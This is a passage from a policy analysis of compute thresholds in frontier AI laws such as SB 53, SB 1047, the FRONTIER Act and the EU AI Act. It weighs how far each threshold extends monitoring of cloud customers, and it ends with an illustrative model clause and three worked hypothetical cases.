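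The prediction is more accurate for established companies. Once any large company can easily train a model above 10^25 operations, the size test alone determines which of them have duties. A bank, carmaker or online retailer that spent $1 billion a year on AI and trained one substantial model would have the same duties as OpenAI. The $500 million limit rises with inflation, but AI revenue across the economy will probably grow much faster than prices.

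The rule for counting training compute could bring such companies in sooner. The framework does not specify whether a company that adapts someone else's model must count the compute used to train the original. If so, a software company with $600 million in AI revenue could become a covered developer by running one cheap fine-tuning job.

Sacks has also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or using regulation to hold back competitors. When he first made the accusation in October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered similar criticism in August 2026. He wrote that the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, in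 a post quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

The charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit the compute threshold well, since McCandlish expected a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. The charge applies better to the duties, because a company that has just passed the size limit would pay for the same evaluators and reports as one with fifty times its revenue.

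### Thresholds of 10^24 and below

The only official American threshold below 10^25 FLOP was the 10^23 FLOP threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110. It would have mostly covered university laboratories and biotechnology companies. There would have been few of them, since few people train biological models that large, but they would have had little in common with OpenAI or Google.

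Limiting a threshold to one kind of data narrows the group it covers but makes it harder to enforce without intrusive checks on everyone else. Eight B200s running a biological model look much like eight running a language model, so a provider asked to find biological models above 10^23 would have to ask thousands of ordinary customers what they were training on, and perhaps check their answers. The order avoided this problem by relying on developers to report themselves.

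MIRI's proposed agreement would prohibit training runs above about 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between about 10^22 and 10^24. Because it aims to prevent anyone from building superhuman AI, it has to set the limit below the compute that companies already use to train their models. Frontier developers would have to stop their large runs. Those still training under monitoring would be universities, drug companies, small start-ups and some individuals, all of whom a 10^26 threshold exempts.

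Advocates of such a treaty can consistently accept this because they think the alternative may be human extinction, and the fourth step of the proportionality test allows greater interference to prevent greater harm. But they could not defend the monitoring as targeted in the sense that supporters of SB 53 mean. The EU's national security exception would also require concrete evidence of the threat, and experts disagree strongly about that evidence. No government has adopted limits this low.

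### Whether the threshold must keep falling

Some argue that threshold erosion makes lowering inevitable. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given dangerous capability, so a threshold must fall just as fast to keep catching models that have it. As it falls, it covers universities and eventually individuals, so on this argument no compute threshold can stay confined to frontier developers for long.

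If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 operations would have to fall to 10^24 after about four years and 10^22 after about eight to keep covering the same capabilities. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the threshold would have to reach 10^24 in less than three years and 10^22 in about five. Cheaper chips would bring small organisations within its scope even sooner.

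The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion also depends on two assumptions. The first is that a capability stays equally dangerous over time. The second part of *Advanced AI Framework* covers ways to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, wherever the capability comes from. If hospitals and power companies have repaired the weaknesses that a 2026 model could exploit, a student who trains its equivalent in 2031 is less of a threat. This works better against cyber attacks than against new pathogens, because companies can repair software in weeks, while defences against a new pathogen take years to build.

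The other assumption is that the law relies on compute alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expected criteria such as training compute to go out of date quickly and doubted that a regulator could easily update them. They would instead regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, whatever the size of any particular model. Under that approach, a fall in the compute needed to train a dangerous model would be no reason to cover students, but a dangerous model trained by a small group would fall outside the law.

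The political record in the United States gives the prediction little support. Federal bills and state laws have used 10^26 for general-purpose models since 2023, even as methods improved. When New York revised its law in 2026, it removed the clause that covered distilled models trained with a small fraction of that compute. Federal compute reporting ended in January 2025 because President Trump revoked the order behind it, and its threshold had not changed by then. The FRONTIER Act would allow its threshold to be raised, but not lowered, without a new vote in Congress.

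In Europe, industry has mainly pushed to raise the 10^25 threshold, which now covers models well behind the leaders. The European Commission can raise or lower it without a new act of the European Parliament.

Despite this record, one of the leading developers now wants a tenfold reduction, and the attack on Hugging Face has made catastrophic risk more prominent in politics. A move from 10^26 to 10^25 in some American law is quite plausible. Further steps to 10^24 or 10^23 seem much less likely, because each would bring in organisations with little money and much public sympathy. A legislature would more probably leave an outdated threshold in place or add a different criterion. Any law that uses compute alone to track a fixed danger therefore faces pressure to lower its threshold. Legislatures can resist that pressure, but the law would then miss some dangerous models.

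### Lower thresholds for reporting and for monitoring

If Congress lowered the threshold to 10^25 and required developers only to file a report, some additional companies would have to file, but nobody would examine any records except the developers' own.

If Congress also ordered cloud providers to find every training run above 10^25, the hypothetical provider might have to look closely at ten times as many customers as it would at 10^26, even if only a few of them had trained such a model. Unlike a lower reporting threshold, a lower monitoring threshold would therefore add people who have no duty under the law.

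The FRONTIER Act falls mostly on the reporting side of this distinction. The Canary Institute complains that the Act gives the government no power to demand documents or issue subpoenas when a company reports an incident. That is a weakness for safety, but it also means that officials using the Act would have little means to examine anyone outside the covered group. Verification organisations could inspect the records of very large developers at any time, though this would apply to only about five companies.

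Some duties blur the distinction because the developer has to do the monitoring. Anthropic's framework would require covered developers to watch for distillation attacks (distillation without the developer's permission) and would create channels for reporting them to the government and other covered developers. To find these attacks, a company has to look for accounts that send unusual numbers or patterns of questions, so it has to analyse ordinary customers' use as well. If a lower threshold brought in one more company with twenty million users, up to twenty million more people would be screened.

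Companies already look for distillation to protect their business, so reporting only confirmed attacks may add little intrusion. Giving outsiders access is more sensitive. Bullock thinks the draft bill's rules on what auditors may see have problems under the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. A lower threshold would extend any such problem to more companies.

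Self-reporting cannot enforce a prohibition, because a developer who intends to break the law will not report it. Enforcing MIRI's limits would therefore require checking on people who had filed nothing. One eight-chip B200 server running efficiently can reach 10^22 FLOP in ten days, so the checks would have to cover small cloud customers and people who own just one server.

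## Writing a threshold that keeps monitoring confined to frontier developers

Lowering the threshold is the most direct way to catch more of the dangerous models, but a legislature that keeps lowering it will eventually require providers to check people who rent a single server. The legislature can also change what the law measures, who may update the threshold, what follows when a developer exceeds it, and what happens to the records. These choices probably affect how many people are examined as much as the number does.

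### What to measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* groups thresholds into four kinds, based on the company, the cost of the model, the model's test results or its impact on the public. It advises legislators to pick the kind that matches their aim, and to ask when a developer will know the measurement and whether an outsider can verify it. The table answers those questions for one measure of each kind.

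| Measure | When the developer knows it | What an outsider needs to check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Records of the chips the developer used | Strong models from small runs |
| Yearly spending on AI research | From its budget and accounts | The company's books | Small firms with dangerous models |
| Results on tests of dangerous abilities | After training | Access to the model | Models that a developer keeps to itself |
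| Number of users | After release | Sales or usage figures | Dangerous models with few users |

The third column matters most for privacy. Checking compute may require a cloud provider's records, which also hold other customers' data. An auditor can check spending from one company's books, and a tester needs only the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the threshold on spending. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on developing AI models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. A bank that spent as much on fraud detection would not be covered, because a fraud detector performs only one task. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

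They don't object to proxies, which the law uses constantly, but they think training compute is a poor one. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and they are almost certain that it was below SB 1047's threshold. They also doubt that legislators can settle what counts toward a model's total, so two states with the same threshold could disagree about whether it covers a particular model. Companies would have an incentive to keep their totals just below the threshold, and officials who knew that would have a reason to audit how laboratories train, which is a serious drawback in a rule meant to limit monitoring.

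Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company operates and has little to do with the size of any one model. For example, a foreign government might steal a training method, or a company might create a risk by combining a model that acts skilfully on its own with a weaker one that knows dangerous biology. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, and contrast it with medicines, which seldom become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

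A law that covers the company doesn't need to define what counts as a new model either. It could require the developer to report at regular intervals on the abilities and dangerous tendencies it has found in any model it is training, storing or offering. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to report on all its 2026 models, whereas SB 53 required a release report only for those above 10^26 FLOP.

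Company-wide duties also reduce employees' privacy. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention vetting new employees and detecting insider threats among the practices that a company-based law could cover, and a company can detect insider threats only by monitoring its staff. That monitoring could affect several thousand employees, but nobody outside the company.

The harder objection is that a small firm can build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. They reply that the largest developers would still need special rules, because the most advanced models would pose risks of their own. They admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. They argue that strict limits on using or possessing powerful models would endanger personal liberty and might not work without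 close international cooperation. They favour heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure.

A spending test doesn't resolve the safety objection. But a law that tries to find every small developer of a dangerous model has to search among everyone who might be one. A legislature that adopts a spending test accepts that it will miss some models in order to avoid that search.

Companies might also split their research budgets among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Courts already disregard such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because so few firms can plausibly claim to be at the frontier.

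*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that thresholds based on company size can err in both directions. A test of total size can include a huge company that is only experimenting with AI, while a headcount test could have excluded Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which were fairly small when the report came out in 2025. A threshold for spending on general-purpose AI avoids most of this problem, though a firm like DeepSeek might still spend less than $1 billion.

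As a compromise, a law can use compute to decide which companies it covers and then apply its duties to the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this could be a sensible intermediate step. The law can also add a size test, as Anthropic's framework does with the revenue and research limits that Baker Botts describes.

Size tests are easy to bargain over. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators raised the bill's revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million as one of several concessions to opponents. Size tests also don't end complaints about burden. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) quotes Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of start-ups, calling the Illinois audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few lawyers or none. Only developers with more than $500 million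 in revenue have to pay for an audit, so his complaint makes more sense as a worry that the limit will fall.

A legislature can tell that a spending threshold is failing if alarming test results keep coming from firms too small to be covered, or if reported research budgets start to cluster just under $1 billion. A compute threshold is failing if the strongest models of the year are trained with less compute than it specifies, as may have happened in 2026.

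### A fixed number or one that moves with the frontier

A fixed compute threshold lets a developer know years ahead whether a planned run will pass it, but the threshold covers more developers over time. Mondaq cites a projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If the ratio of models to developers matched that of Epoch AI's 2025 list, 200 models would come from more than 70 developers.

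The law could instead use a threshold like the one Kumar and Manning modelled, which is always a tenth of the largest training run so far. Definitions of frontier AI have already moved in this direction. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the British government once defined frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced models" and later dropped the word "today's", a change that implies the frontier moves as models improve.

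A tenth of the largest publicly known training run is now about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Few developers publish their compute totals, so a regulator would need confidential filings to find the true maximum. It would also have to announce the resulting threshold before each year began so that developers could plan.

One developer could also move the threshold for everyone if it is tied to the largest run. Suppose the largest runs of the five leading companies are 5 × 10^27, 6 × 10^26, 5 × 10^26, 4 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of the largest would be 5 × 10^26, which only the first two companies exceed. A threshold at a tenth of the median would be 5 × 10^25, which all five exceed. A drafter who wants a moving threshold should therefore tie it to several developers.

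A rising threshold benefits the customers being screened. If it rose as fast as chips improved, the hypothetical cloud provider could keep using bills to rule out all but about 350 of them.

But the choice also depends on what the threshold is for. If legislators mainly fear unfamiliar abilities that appear first in the biggest models, a threshold that rises with those models' training compute makes sense. If they fear one particular ability, such as help with making a pathogen, the threshold should follow the compute needed for that ability, which falls over time. A single number can't do both, and a law that combines two must choose which one applies. If it uses the lower number, it will cover more and more developers. If it uses the higher one, it will stay narrow but miss more models with the dangerous ability.

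A fixed compute threshold has become too low if the list of filers grows every year while tests find little of concern in most of the new models. With a moving threshold, the warning sign is that a company drops off the list because a competitor trained a larger model, even though its own models are as capable as before.

### Who may change the number

Ziosi and her co-authors, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, count the first choice of whom to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but that evidence helps only if someone has the power to act on it.

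| Law or bill | Who may change the compute threshold | Direction | Main limit on the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, every year | Either | Approval by a nine-member board; a cost condition that the agency could not change |
| SB 53 | The legislature, advised every year by the Department of Technology | Either | A vote on a new statute |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Reductions need an act of Congress |
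| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by delegated act | Either | The European Parliament or the Council can object |

Under AGORA's copy of SB 1047, the California Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds for new and fine-tuned models every year from 2027. If the agency did nothing, the original thresholds would have stayed in force. The board that had to approve its regulations would have included people from the AI industry and the open-source community, as well as experts in weapons and cybersecurity.

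Two details would have weakened this power. First, the bill required the agency to consider, among other evidence, the compute used to train covered models that seemed likely to cause serious harm. Every covered model is above the threshold by definition, so this evidence could never have shown that the threshold was too high. Second, the bill covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, which buys between 3.6 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP on the rental assumptions used earlier. If the agency had cut the compute threshold to 10^25, it would have brought in no model below 3.6 × 10^25 and, at the lowest rental prices, no additional model at all. The cost condition would have protected small developers if the agency had lowered the threshold too far, but it would also have limited the bill to larger and larger models as computing got cheaper.

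An earlier version of SB 53 similarly let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The department must consider similar thresholds in federal and international law, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). Those thresholds differ, since the EU uses 10^25 and American bills mostly use 10^26. The legislature can also ignore the recommendations.

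If legislators set the threshold, the law can't be extended to new people without a public vote, but the process is slow. A delegated act is faster. The European Commission adopts it under a power in the original law, and it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. The recent federal order is the fastest and least open arrangement because it lets the director of an intelligence agency set the threshold. Unless the director publishes it, a company cannot tell in advance whether it is covered.

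A drafter can decide who may change each threshold by how the change would affect people outside the covered group. Lowering the threshold above which developers must file would require a few more companies to fill in a form, so the Office that runs the scheme can reasonably have that power, within limits set by statute. Lowering the level at which cloud providers must question customers may expose thousands of people who have no duties under the scheme to questioning, so that change should need a vote of the legislature.

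If an agency can change the threshold, the danger is that it will lower it repeatedly without publishing evidence that models of the newly covered size can do serious harm. A legislature is more likely to receive the same recommendation every year and pass nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that somebody should be able to replace compute with another measure if it stops being useful, a power that SB 1047's agency lacked.

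### Compute first, then capability tests

Koessler and colleagues propose different uses for three kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds identify the models that deserve a closer look. Capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous without further precautions, determine when a developer must add safety measures or pause. Risk thresholds specify how much harm society will accept, and at what likelihood. Risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for decisions, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough, so Koessler and colleagues would use them mainly to help set capability thresholds.

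To set a capability threshold, a regulator or company first decides how large an increase in some harm is acceptable, for example a 0.01 percent rise in the chance that a malicious group obtains a biological weapon. It then traces the ways a model could contribute to that harm and estimates the level of ability at which the increase would exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies mostly consider whether an ability could lead to disaster at all, and neglect how likely that is. This can make their capability thresholds stricter than necessary, since an attacker may lack access to the model or face good defences.

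Testing after a compute filter also addresses a problem Ball and Ramakrishnan raise. If a law applied only to developers whose models had shown dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them. When compute determines who has to test, and the results determine their other duties, a developer cannot avoid the law by choosing not to look. It can still run weak tests, so someone else should run some of the tests.

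Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recently signed state laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and the other a register of AI auditors. The state's November report recommends independent testing and shutdown orders. If crossing a compute threshold were enough to expose a developer to these measures, the state would struggle to explain why a milder rule would not do. That would be much easier to explain if a test had already found that the model could attack a power grid.

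Risk evaluations give less warning than compute estimates and are easier to dispute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends using compute only as an initial filter but does not settle which evaluations to trust.

Regulators need another way to identify models that the compute threshold misses. The European Commission can consider other features of a model, such as its number of parameters, its energy use, its test results or whether it has 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models below 10^25 FLOP that may pose systemic risk. Neither method requires searching cloud customers' records. But they make the law less predictable, because a company cannot calculate whether the panel will flag its model.

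The threshold is too high if the panel keeps naming models whose developers never had to file, and too low if almost none of the models above it turn out to be dangerous. If outside testers regularly find abilities that developers' own tests missed, the problem is with those tests.

### Limits on records, and a yearly count

SB 1047's section on customer checks did not limit how the Attorney General could use the records that cluster operators had to keep for seven years.

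SB 53 is more careful with what it collects. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that only staff with a specific need may see developers' reports on the internal use of their models, and that the state's public records law does not cover those reports. State officials may pass on incident reports after weighing trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security, but users' privacy is not on that list. The omission matters little when the reports are about models, but a report on how someone misused a chatbot could easily include that person's conversations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers privacy largely irrelevant to the disclosures it recommends, with possible exceptions for training data and detailed usage data. A statute could keep individual users' records out of routine filings.

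Rules on compute records need to cover deletion, sharing and reuse. If a provider asks a customer what she is computing and her answer clears her, the provider no longer needs the answer and can delete it within weeks. The provider should tell officials only about customers who seem to be training above the threshold and have not filed. Officials should use those names only to enforce the compute law.

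Quick deletion makes it harder to catch a developer who spreads a run over a long period or several providers, because nobody can compare this month's answers with last year's. An official with a particular suspect could still request billing records. Signs that the limits were failing would be requests from other agencies, files kept past their deletion date and new statutes that add "related purposes".

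A yearly count of the developers the law covers and the people examined to find them would let outsiders judge whether monitoring is still narrow. Critics could see how far the American phone-records programme reached beyond its 40 targets only because the government published the number of records as well as the number of targets. SB 53 requires yearly reports from 2027 on safety incidents and employees' complaints, but these need not include either count.

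The invented provider, with its five frontier developers, shows why both numbers are necessary. The 2024 identity rule would have required checks on 20,000 customers for each of those developers, while questioning only customers with 1,000 or more connected chips would have involved at most 100 for each. A government that published only the number of covered developers would report five in both cases.

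### A model clause

The clause below combines these choices. The numbers are illustrative, and "the Office" is whatever agency runs the scheme.

1. Anyone who plans to train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the Office before training starts. The Office gives them a receipt.
2. A developer that has trained or begun to train such a model, and that with its affiliates spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and let approved testers examine all its general-purpose models. Testers receive no records of individual users.
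3. If approved testers find that a model that somebody has released, or notified under paragraph 1, reaches a published capability threshold, its developer has the duties in paragraph 2 for that model, whatever the developer's size.
4. Once a year, with published reasons, the Office may change the number in paragraph 1 to anything between 3 × 10^24 and 10^26 operations. It may raise the speed in paragraph 5 but not lower it.
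5. A cloud provider must ask customers what they are computing only if they hold connected AI chips with a combined peak speed above 2 × 10^18 operations per second for more than 30 days. It reports to the Office only those who appear to be training above the number in paragraph 1 and cannot show a receipt.
6. The provider deletes the answers of customers it has cleared within 30 days. The Office may use a provider's report only to enforce this law, and deletes it after a year unless a case is open.
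7. Every January the Office publishes how many developers had duties under paragraphs 1, 2 and 3, how many customers the providers questioned and reported, and how many of those reported it cleared.

What counts toward a total would need its own definition. The lower limit in paragraph 4 allows for about a year of improvement in training methods at the slowest published rate, after which the legislature would have to decide again. The speed in paragraph 5 equals that of about 900 B200 chips, so the hypothetical provider would question at most 560 customers at a time.

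The first of three hypothetical parties is a frontier laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on AI. It trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and five with between 2 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. It files six notices, and its heavier duties apply to all six models, whereas SB 53 would require a release report only for the largest. Its cloud provider asks what it is doing, sees the receipts and reports nothing. Testers examine the models but not users' conversations, so they may miss forms of misuse that show up only there.

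The second is a university. Its genomics group trains a model with 10^23 operations on eight B200s over 100 days, and its students rent chips two at a time. Neither the group nor the students file anything or are asked any questions. Its climate scientists rent 2,000 B200s for two months, so the provider asks what the chips are for. They say they are simulating the atmosphere, the provider's existing power and network records fit that answer, and the provider deletes the answer within 30 days. The weak point is the genomics model, which could be dangerous despite its small size. If the university releases it, testers can examine it and paragraph 3 may apply. If the group keeps it private, nobody will find it through the clause.

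The third is a start-up with no revenue, which spends $200 million a year and trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations on 4,000 B200s. Renting them for 100 days costs about $19 million at $2 per chip-hour. The start-up would have no duties under SB 53, the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's framework. Under this rule it files one notice. If testers then find that the model can break into company networks, the start-up must publish a safety framework, report incidents and give testers access to that model. That would be expensive for a small firm, and the state could reasonably pay for the tests. If the testers find nothing, the start-up has no further duties.

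If the start-up files nothing, its 4,000 chips still put it well above the speed in paragraph 5, so the provider asks for a receipt and reports that the start-up has none. With 800 chips, the start-up could still reach 10^25 operations in 100 days, but the provider would not ask for a receipt. A legislature could close that gap by lowering the speed to 2 × 10^17, but the hypothetical provider would then have to question up to 5,600 customers instead of 560.
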